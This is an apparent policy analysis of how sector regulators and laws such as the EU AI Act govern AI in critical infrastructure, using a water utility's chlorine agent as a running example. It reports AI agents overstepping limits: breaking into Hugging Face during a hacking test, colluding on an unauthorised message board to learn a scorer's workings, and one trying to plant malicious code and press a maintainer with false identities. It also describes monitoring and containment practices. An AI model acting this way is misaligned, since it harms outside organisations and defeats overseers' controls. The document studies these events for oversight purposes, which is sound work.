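Under EASA's approach, an applicant must define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the AI is meant to work. For a camera system that helps a pilot line up with a runway, this might include the light, the visibility and the types of runway marking. The applicant must then show that the training data cover that range and that the trained model performs across it. In slides EASA presented in November 2025, some objectives apply from Level 1 upwards and others only from Level 2, so applicants have more to prove as the AI takes a larger part in decisions. Under EASA's earlier concept papers, applicants also record data while the system is in service and use it to keep reassessing safety.

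EASA's specifications are only proposed, and the FAA's roadmap is a plan. But the law in both jurisdictions requires manufacturers to obtain a certificate and to get approval for changes to a certified design.

### Banking

US bank regulators have written about faulty models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin on credit scoring. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued general guidance on *model risk*, the harm that can follow when a bank bases a decision on a model's output. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

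The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes in some detail how a bank can find out whether a model works. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its outputs with what later happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of loans would default and 5% did, the bank would check the gap against a threshold it had set, and might adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The bank keeps monitoring the model because customers and markets change. The people who do this work need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

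Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need may start using a model sooner if it takes more care over the model's limitations and adds suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even when the vendor will not share its code or data.

The guidance is weaker than this detail suggests. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on them soon. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many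 questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to work out the risks of agents for themselves.

The OCC partly answered that complaint on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its examiners. The framework deals mainly with generative AI and agents, and has sixteen components and four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy whose failure could affect customers or the bank's finances.

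In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, so technical sophistication does not determine a system's tier. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes how a bank may write down, before deployment and after any material change, what a system is for, what data it may access and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank can write these limits in testable terms. If an agent exceeds them, examiners may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

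This part of the OCC's approach would help the water utility. Suppose its agent raises the chlorine dose above its permitted limit just before a storm, and the higher dose turns out to be right. The utility would still investigate, because an agent that ignored its limits once could do so again with a worse result.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) identifies another difference from the April guidance. A single validation may not be enough for a system whose answers vary or whose vendor can update it without warning. The OCC therefore raises the issue of vendors notifying banks when they change a model. It also wants banks to consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's important actions, and having a way to suspend the agent or reverse what it did, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains.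 The framework is advice to examiners. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Banks have a third document, which came from industry. On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, along with a lexicon of AI terms. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* reports that more than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. The framework turns NIST's general one into 230 control objectives, each a specific result that a bank should be able to show. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that a questionnaire first establishes how far a bank has gone with AI, and that the controls are grouped by stage so that a bank new to AI does not face all 230 at once. The framework is non-binding, though ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes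 AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that examiners, auditors and contract parties will refer to it.

Whether or not these documents are binding, they are backed by inspectors who already ask about AI. In June 2026, sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks where they use AI, how they manage vendors and whether they have "kill switches". CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* quotes one source as saying that AI came up in every examination. By October, regulators had moved on to agents, asking what limits they have, whether a bank can audit their decisions and how it would shut them down, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and the US regulators declined to comment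 or did not respond, but these accounts are still the best evidence in any of the four sectors that officials are checking how operators control AI in service.

The examiners' authority is not secure, however. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the three agencies to withdraw policy changes that she said curb examiners' enforcement powers.

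### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer to the problem of updates. A manufacturer applying to sell an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make later, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A change outside the plan can still require a new application.

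Suppose a hospital scanner's software looks for strokes. The maker might plan to retrain it each year on images from new hospitals and release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed test set. The FDA would judge that rule once, in advance. If the maker wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would have to ask the FDA again.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is voluntary, but an authorisation that includes such a plan is legally binding.

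### The sectors compared

| Sector | Evidence before use | Changes after deployment | Monitoring | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, US | None specific to AI; industry templates in preparation | General controls on critical computer systems | None specific to AI | No AI standard for grid operations; data-centre standards proposed |
| Nuclear, US, UK and Canada | Depends on the consequences of failure and on autonomy | Ordinary licensing rules | A matter of lifecycle management, with no set measures | Joint paper is neither requirement nor guidance; licences binding |
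| Aviation, US | The FAA and applicant work it out by project | Approval of changes to a certified design | Methods still in development | Roadmap published; certification binding |
| Aviation, EU | Defined operating conditions, AI assurance and human-factors work | Approval of changes to a certified design | Data recorded in service for safety assessment | AI specifications proposed; certification binding |
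| Banking, conventional models | Validation, with an exception for urgent need | Adjust, recalibrate or rebuild if results deviate | Compare predictions with outcomes | Voluntary guidance |
| Banking, generative AI and agents | Documented purpose and testable limits | Review after a material change | Records of actions, human oversight and a means of suspension | Guidance for examiners; creates no new duties |
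| Medical devices, US | FDA authorisation where the device needs it | Planned changes need no new application | Tests of each update under the plan | Voluntary guidance; authorisation binding |

The status column weakens the argument for sector regulation because it shows that these authorities have strong legal powers but, outside medical devices, have hardly used them to set requirements for AI. Supporters can reply that the older duties still apply. An airline cannot escape certification by calling a faulty component AI, and a bank that loses money through an unsupervised agent may face action for unsafe practice. But operators must still guess how an old rule applies to a new kind of system, much as they must when they follow the nine-agency principles.

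### Practices that several sectors have reached

Although the sectors face different hazards, their regulators all tie approval to a bounded use. EASA does this with an operational design domain, the OCC with a statement of purpose, and the FDA by limiting future changes to those in the plan. In each case, a system that is sound within its bounds may be unfit for use outside them.

They also keep a person or an older method in reserve. ERCOT's models advise operators, who make the decision, and EASA's proposal extends only to human and AI teamwork. Banks are to consider how they would suspend an agent and keep critical services going without it. According to Steptoe, the OCC adds that overseers need enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. A night-shift worker who has to approve forty set-point changes an hour probably lacks the practical ability, despite having the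 authority.

Change control is the third practice they share, although its form varies. The FDA approves some changes in advance, nuclear plants screen each change individually, and the OCC suggests that banks review a system's purpose and limits after a material change.

This agreement would prove more if all the sectors had reached it independently, but some borrowed from common sources. The Treasury's framework builds on NIST's, EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU AI Act, and The Air Current judged that the FAA had aligned itself with an emerging industry consensus. The overlap between nuclear regulators and the OCC is stronger evidence because they had little reason to copy each other. Three nuclear authorities in 2024 and the OCC, a bank supervisor, in 2026 made controls depend on the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy. If specialists in reactors and in payments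 reach the same starting point, a common framework could reasonably adopt it for everyone. Sector regulators would then be needed mainly for the figures and tests.

### Where the sectors conflict

Whether AI may keep learning in service would be harder to settle under a common framework. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reported that the nuclear regulators listed the ability to be "dynamically retrained" on new information among AI's possible benefits. The FAA treats learning in operation as a separate and harder case. Bank guidance assumes that models will need recalibration, and the FDA allows updates within a plan.

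A vendor might sell a model that predicts pump failures and retrains itself every month. A bank could use it to maintain the cooling in its computer rooms and check it just by comparing its predictions with actual breakdowns. In an aircraft fuel system, each retraining could count as a change to a certified design if the model affected flight safety. Both approaches are sensible, and a single rule on retraining would be too strict for the bank or too lax for the airline.

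Sectors differ on explainability partly because their explanations are for different people. A bank's validator may spend weeks on a model, and where the theory behind it is hard to assess, the April guidance accepts measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. A customer refused a loan is entitled under US law to the main reasons. A pilot needs an explanation short enough to act on at once. A tool that ranks the twenty most influential inputs might satisfy the validator but be useless to the pilot. The OCC treats the ability to explain or trace outputs as one factor in a system's risk, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. A bank could therefore presumably make up for a poor explanation with tighter limits elsewhere.

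The deepest conflict is over statistical evidence, as a short calculation shows. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run of ln(20)/λ hours, or about 3/λ, which brings that chance down to 5%.

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours. A single test system would have to run without fault for some 340,000 years, and a thousand copies would still need 340 years each. A bank that will accept one wrong decision in 10,000 has a much easier task. By the same formula, it needs about 30,000 correct decisions in a row, and a bank that screens a million card payments a day makes that many in 43 minutes. It must then wait for customers to dispute payments before it knows which decisions were wrong,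 which should take a few months at most.

Banks can therefore rely largely on results, whereas aviation regulators have to examine how the developer built the system and what protects the aircraft if one part fails. For conventional software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Nobody can do that with the millions of learned numbers in a neural network, which is a large part of why the FAA still lacks a method. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but a model's perfect record over a summer is weak evidence of how it will perform in winter.

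A shared framework could require every operator to state what statistical evidence it has, but it could not set a single standard for how much is enough for all of them. The case for sector regulators is strongest on this point.

### Weak regulators and vendors with many customers

The case for sector regulators is stronger in electricity, nuclear power, aviation and banking, which all have well-established regulators, than in water. The US has roughly 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny, and states do most of the enforcement. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations challenged the order in court, and the EPA withdrew it that October. If the agency could not add passwords and network security to an inspection, it probably could not add AI agents without a new law. Water utilities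 would then have a regulator that understands water treatment but may be unable to require tests of a model that recommends chlorine doses.

Vendors have a different complaint, which is that a company selling the same maintenance model to a power utility, a nuclear plant, an airline, a bank and a hospital could face five regimes. It might have to describe the model's limits as a design domain for one customer and a statement of purpose for another, then run separate tests for each. Large vendors can pay for this work, but small ones may leave the stricter sectors, and operators there would have fewer products to choose from. Even within banking, a vendor has to work out whether its product falls under the April guidance, the November framework or both, since one product can combine a conventional scoring model with an agent that acts on the score.

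Supporters of sector regulation reply that much of the evidence is reusable. A description of the training data, a list of known failures and a version log would serve all five customers. SAFERai.power's planned templates would let a supplier document these once for many utilities. The Treasury's framework does more to make evidence reusable across sectors, because it keeps NIST's categories and adds to them. A vendor that has organised its evidence under those categories would have a good start with a bank. According to KPMG, the framework also draws on the EU AI Act, bank guidance and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The remaining tests differ because the hazards do, and a vendor that cannot afford to show that its model is safe in an aircraft should not sell it to airlines.

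The reply is convincing about testing but less so about paperwork. Cross-references between documents also go out of date. The Treasury's framework cites the 2011 bank guidance on model risk, which regulators replaced two months after the framework appeared. Someone has to keep five sets of headings consistent, and no sector regulator has that job. In a workable division, a common framework such as NIST's would set the vocabulary and the format of evidence, and the authority that licenses the plant would decide how much evidence to require. Vendors would no longer have to describe one model in five ways, but this would do little for operators in sectors whose regulator cannot require any evidence.

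## The case for binding law

A statute can bind operators whose regulator has no power to ask about AI, and vendors that no infrastructure regulator licenses. Supporters think a legal duty is necessary because operators and vendors pay for testing and monitoring, but other people suffer most of the harm when these aren't done.

Suppose thorough testing of the water utility's chlorine model costs €200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious dosing failure from 2% to 0.5%. A failure would cost €40 million in illness, lost business and emergency water, of which the utility would bear €5 million. On average, testing saves society 1.5% of €40 million, or €600,000 a year, which is three times its cost. But it saves the utility only 1.5% of €5 million, or €75,000, so a manager who looks only at the utility's accounts would refuse to pay for it. In general, if tests cost C and lower the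 chance of failure by Δp, an operator that bears Lₒ of a total loss L has a financial reason to skip worthwhile tests whenever Δp × Lₒ < C < Δp × L.

The vendor may have even less at stake, because software contracts commonly cap its liability. A vendor that tests thoroughly also has to charge more than a rival that doesn't, and a small utility can't easily tell which product was tested better. A law that requires every vendor to test thoroughly removes the rival's price advantage.

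Lawsuits often fail to make the party at fault pay for all the harm it causes. Steven Shavell's 1984 paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* gives two reasons: that party may be unable to pay, or may never be sued. A small utility could not pay €40 million, and without good logs its customers would struggle to prove that the model caused their illness.

The calculation leaves out some motives. Water engineers drink the water too, and many would test the model regardless of the financial return. But a voluntary framework already reaches those engineers, so the case for law depends on the people who would not test without a legal duty. It also depends on whether that duty would lead them to run useful tests or just produce documents.

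### What the EU AI Act covers

The main law of this kind is the EU AI Act, which imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of Annex III puts AI for water supply and the other listed infrastructure in that class if its maker intends it as a safety component. Most disputes about who has duties will therefore be about what counts as a "safety component".

The Act's *Recital 55* describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's general definition of a safety component. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation does not qualify if those purposes are unrelated to safety. But AI does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety,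 whatever its maker intended. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this second criterion can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published that May, take a narrower view of infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they add a condition not found in point 2 itself, that the organisation using the AI must be a "critical entity" designated by its government under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a city's water company but unregulated at a small town's.

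AI used solely for cybersecurity is exempt. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a tool that monitors a power grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts staff, but works independently of the OT that controls the grid. A security tool that could disconnect a pump controller on its own would presumably be harder to exempt, since its false alarms could stop the pumps.

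Other examples from the Service Desk are hard to reconcile. An AI water-pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water are both in scope, but predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline is out of scope if separate safety systems keep working. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions is high-risk in one example, while similar software is exempt in another because a person checks the anomalies. Yet the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement does not affect classification.

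The Commission also exempts AI that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a fault could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. This is hard to reconcile with the Omnibus, where the test is whether failure would endanger health and safety, and the link need not be direct. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicted that the final guidelines would appear by the end of 2026.

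### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which places the system on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Normally, the vendor is the provider and the water utility is the deployer.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Follow the instructions, and use relevant input data where it controls them |
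| Logging | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained staff with the authority to intervene |
| Robustness | Declare the system's accuracy, and protect it against faults and attacks such as poisoned data | No separate duty |
| Post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Watch the system in use, warn the provider of risks and suspend use if it may be dangerous |

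Some of these provisions fit working plants well. The Act's stop button must let a system "come to a halt in a safe state", which is close to how a safety engineer would put it. The duty to set thresholds before testing also goes further than the nine-agency principles.

The provider must also use data that represent the conditions in which the system will work, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. Deployers of infrastructure AI don't have to do the fundamental-rights assessment that the Act requires of some other deployers. Breaching the main duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq, though smaller companies face the lower of the two limits.

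### The water utility under the Act

If the utility is in the EU and its government has designated it a critical entity, its chlorine model is probably high-risk, because a wrong dose can make people ill. The vendor could argue that the model only optimises chemical use and that a member of staff approves each dose. The Commission's examples of exempt grid systems partly support that argument, but the Omnibus text seems to count more strongly against it.

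If the model is high-risk, the vendor must decide before testing how large an error is tolerable. It must also choose training data that cover storms and winter as well as summer, and publish the model's accuracy in the instructions. The utility may benefit most from post-market monitoring. A single plant can easily mistake model drift for a week of poor river conditions, but a vendor that collects results from forty plants is more likely to spot it. The utility would still need enough trained staff at night to question the model's advice.

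Whether point 2 covers the AI agent depends on what the agent is allowed to do. It probably covers an agent that changes chlorine set-points, but not one that only drafts work orders. The vendor can't avoid coverage by selling the set-point function as a separate module, because the draft guidelines require companies to assess systems of several agents or modules as a whole, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

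If the vendor sells the agent only for paperwork and the utility connects it to the set-points, that change of purpose makes the agent high-risk. The utility then becomes its provider and takes on all the duties in the middle column of the table. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must supply technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system, as many vendors will surely do in their terms.

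The Act also extends to the large AI company that supplies the agent's model. The provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This gives the provider a legal basis for demands that a small utility could not press on its own, though the parties still have to negotiate the agreement's terms.

### The delay and the missing standards

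None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed them mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were not ready in time.

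The standards matter because the Act itself sets few figures. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, while the rest were still in development.

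The published standard could help the chlorine vendor organise its approvals and records. It covers how a company manages its work, so it is unlikely to specify how many floods the vendor should include in its tests. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans. The guidance will include a template, but the Omnibus made the template voluntary and removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one. Vendors will have three months between that deadline and the start of the duty.

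### Montana's law for infrastructure operators

In the United States, Montana's Right to Compute Act applies directly to operators. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The tracker lists the act under its original title, which refers to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", but the enacted law does not require shutdowns.

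Montana's Right to Compute bill of January 2025 would have required operators to have a way to shut the AI down and return control to people (Digital Policy Alert, *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*). An early version would also have required them to test and annually review a policy that included a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without AI (Montana Legislature, *SB 212*, 2025).

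Lawmakers dropped all of this from the final text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The act requires an operator whose facility is wholly or partly controlled by a "critical artificial intelligence system" to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The operator must consider NIST's AI RMF, a standard the act cites as "ISO/IEC 4200" (apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001), or another recognised framework. The operator writes the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline, and does not have to test it or file it with anyone. The act sets no penalty for failing to write one.

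The definitions weaken the duty further. AI is "critical" if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act never defines "consequential decision". The act excludes cybersecurity tools, as the EU does, and also technology that communicates in natural language to give information or recommendations, if an acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful content. The vendor of the water utility's agent could plausibly claim the natural-language exclusion for the agent's work orders, but less plausibly for its changes to set-points.

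A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. Federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to prepare emergency response plans. On a literal reading, such a plan might satisfy Montana's law even if it never mentions AI.

The rest of the act restricts government by requiring any state or local measure that limits the private use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Lawmakers listed an AI risk policy for infrastructure as one such interest, which leaves some room for this duty. Montana shows that a US state can write NIST's voluntary framework into a statute, but an operator that ignores the statute appears to risk little.

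### State laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed more substantial laws, but these bind developers of the most advanced AI models, not infrastructure operators. California's took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York revised its law to bring it closer to California's, and the revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

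At the water utility, such a law could bind only the large AI company whose language model runs the agent. The chlorine model is far too small to qualify, and its vendor has no duty under these laws to tell the utility anything. Most infrastructure failures would also fall far short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

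### Federal and British proposals

Congress does not appear to have imposed any AI-specific duty on infrastructure operators as of early December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that, like the state laws, is aimed at developers. It would require them to submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

Britain has no general AI statute. In 2024 the government promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it does not seem to have introduced such a bill. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which went to Parliament in November 2025, applies more directly to infrastructure. It extends existing cybersecurity duties to data centres, large providers of outsourced IT and certain critical suppliers. A hacked AI system could fall under those duties, but a chlorine model that slowly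 loses accuracy would not, because no attack is involved.

### Delay and the systems already in use

Opponents of binding law can point out that the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so infrastructure operators will have waited more than six years for its main duties to apply. AI agents were barely on sale when drafting began. Supporters answer that voluntary work is also slow, and that a known date gives companies a reason to prepare. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not expect another extension. That advice is sensible, but the original date of August 2026 was also fixed, and it was postponed.

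The exemption for older systems is a more serious problem. A system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union applies this exemption by type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one chlorine system in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to some town-owned utilities.

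This exemption can matter for decades in industrial plants because equipment can stay in place that long, while in an office it might not matter for long because software changes quickly. The rule also gives a vendor a reason not to improve an old model if the improvement could count as a significant change. Lawmakers wanted to spare companies from recertifying equipment they had already sold, but setting a final date for private operators too would have served the plants better.

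### Overlap with existing safety law

Manufacturers complain that they have to prove the same thing twice, once under the AI Act and again under the safety law for their product. The EU accepted part of this complaint. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements and required the Commission to add matching AI rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may waive particular AI Act duties where existing law gives equal protection. AI systems that meet the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products can also count as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

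The power to remove duties does not cover infrastructure systems under Annex III, so a vendor to water utilities cannot use it, however strict the existing drinking-water rules are. The vendor can still combine its AI risk assessment with other risk procedures that EU law already requires. The objection is fair where two authorities want separate tests of the same fault. It is weaker for model drift, because drinking-water law limits what may be in the water but does not address whether a model was trained on winter data.

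### Compliance without safety

A vendor can fill in every document and still sell a poor model. Vendors of infrastructure AI check their own compliance and decide which remaining risks are acceptable. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

The Act sets no figure that would settle which of the two utilities is right, the one that stops trusting the chlorine model when its dose differs from the old calculation by 10% or the one that does so at 40%. But the vendor must write down its thresholds and test results, and the authority can demand the file, question the reasoning and order a correction. Under voluntary guidance, nobody outside the company has a right to see the file. This is an improvement, but it depends on the authority having someone who understands chlorine, and delays in setting up authorities were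 one reason the duties were postponed. Because the duties have not begun, there is no enforcement record to judge them by.

The law may also tempt vendors to describe their products in ways that attract less scrutiny. A vendor might say that its software "optimises chemical costs" rather than "keeps drinking water safe". The rule that AI counts if its failure would endanger health is meant to stop this, and the Commission's final examples will affect how well it works.

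### Federal pre-emption of state law

American critics of state AI laws argue that a vendor should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to strike it down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws.

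Supporters of state law reply that a patchwork is better than nothing while Congress fails to act, and that the states have limited the differences between their laws. New York brought its text closer to California's, and Montana accepts plans that operators made under federal requirements. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with a federal duty, infrastructure operators would notice little change, because Montana requires so little of them. The larger loss would be the published safety plans and incident reports of the companies that build the most advanced models.

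## The case for starting with the AI developers

A law can require a utility or its vendor to test an AI agent, but neither can usually correct a fault in the agent's language model. Only the developer that trained the model can do that, unless it has published the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Even then, few utilities could do the work. The water utility can rewrite its agent's instructions and restrict what the agent can access. But if the model tends to work around obstacles when a task is hard, that tendency will remain, both in the utility's agent and in those of the model's other customers.

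People who would start with the developers see the sectors' shared dependence on a few suppliers as an opportunity too. When a developer corrects a fault, all its customers benefit, and thousands of operators do not have to find it separately.

Developers are also better placed to notice rare faults. Suppose a model breaks its instructions once in every 100,000 tasks. A utility whose agent does 50 tasks a day would wait about five and a half years, on average, to see one failure. If 2,000 organisations use the model at that rate, the developer could see about one a day. But the developer would need its customers' records, which a plant that guards its engineering data may not want to send.

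The last part of the argument is that an agent can harm organisations that never chose to use it. Two breaches in 2026 made this claim much harder to dismiss.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and published a technical report in August.

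In a separate investigation, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. It also reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. No outside hacker directed the agents. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

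The other breach affected the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor. The article does not describe what happened inside the portal. Hugging Face detected its own breach and disclosed it within days, but an organisation that does not detect a breach depends on the developer to report it.

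Neither victim had deployed the agents that entered its systems, so advice on choosing and monitoring its own AI would not have prevented either breach, but tighter controls at the developer might have. The same is true of the breaches by Anthropic's models during misconfigured evaluations.

Government testers have seen similar behaviour. In July the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the 8% rate is weak evidence about commercial products, but the tests do show that the problem can arise without an attacker.

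### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued voluntary guidance aimed mainly at AI developers, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST presented the guidance as progress on the AI Action Plan, and members of a NIST consortium group on monitoring and containing agents gave feedback on it.

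The guidance introduces the term *SI control incident* for an event in which an AI agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed it to take, and the action compromises a policy, control or security measure. The agent's operator must have imposed that measure, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The operator here is whoever runs the agent, which during a test is usually the developer or an outside evaluator, not a power company. The event can happen in development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside. An *SI control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

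Federal law already defines a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that in a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as happened at Hugging Face. But a control incident can also involve an agent making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders or manipulating physical actuators such as pumps.

The agencies exclude actions that an adversary caused. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document the agent reads, or plants a backdoor in the model, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed.

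If the water utility's agent got round its limit and raised the chlorine set-point too far because this clears an alarm sooner, that would be a control incident. If the controller rejected the attempt, it would probably be a near-miss. If the agent made the same change because of an attacker's note in the maintenance records, it would be a cybersecurity incident instead. Drift in the chlorine model would be neither, because that model is not an agent and breaks no limit. The utility may need days to work out whether there was an attacker, but it has to correct the chlorine immediately in either case.

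### The ten practices

**Prepare.** Practice 1 covers technical controls. An agent should have only the access its task requires and, where possible, run on infrastructure that the developer uses once and discards. Any network connection should go through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved addresses. Developers should also limit communication between agents to the intended channels, the control that failed when OpenAI's agents shared a message board. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to give particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

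Developers should state the task's limits in the agent's instructions and be able to shut the agent down quickly. They should still assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The agencies would allow AI attackers only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. They leave AI red-teaming of critical systems to future work.

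Practice 2 prepares the organisation and its staff. Developers decide in advance how to recognise control incidents and score their severity, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect the attack with the test sooner. Developers should also bring in independent auditors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

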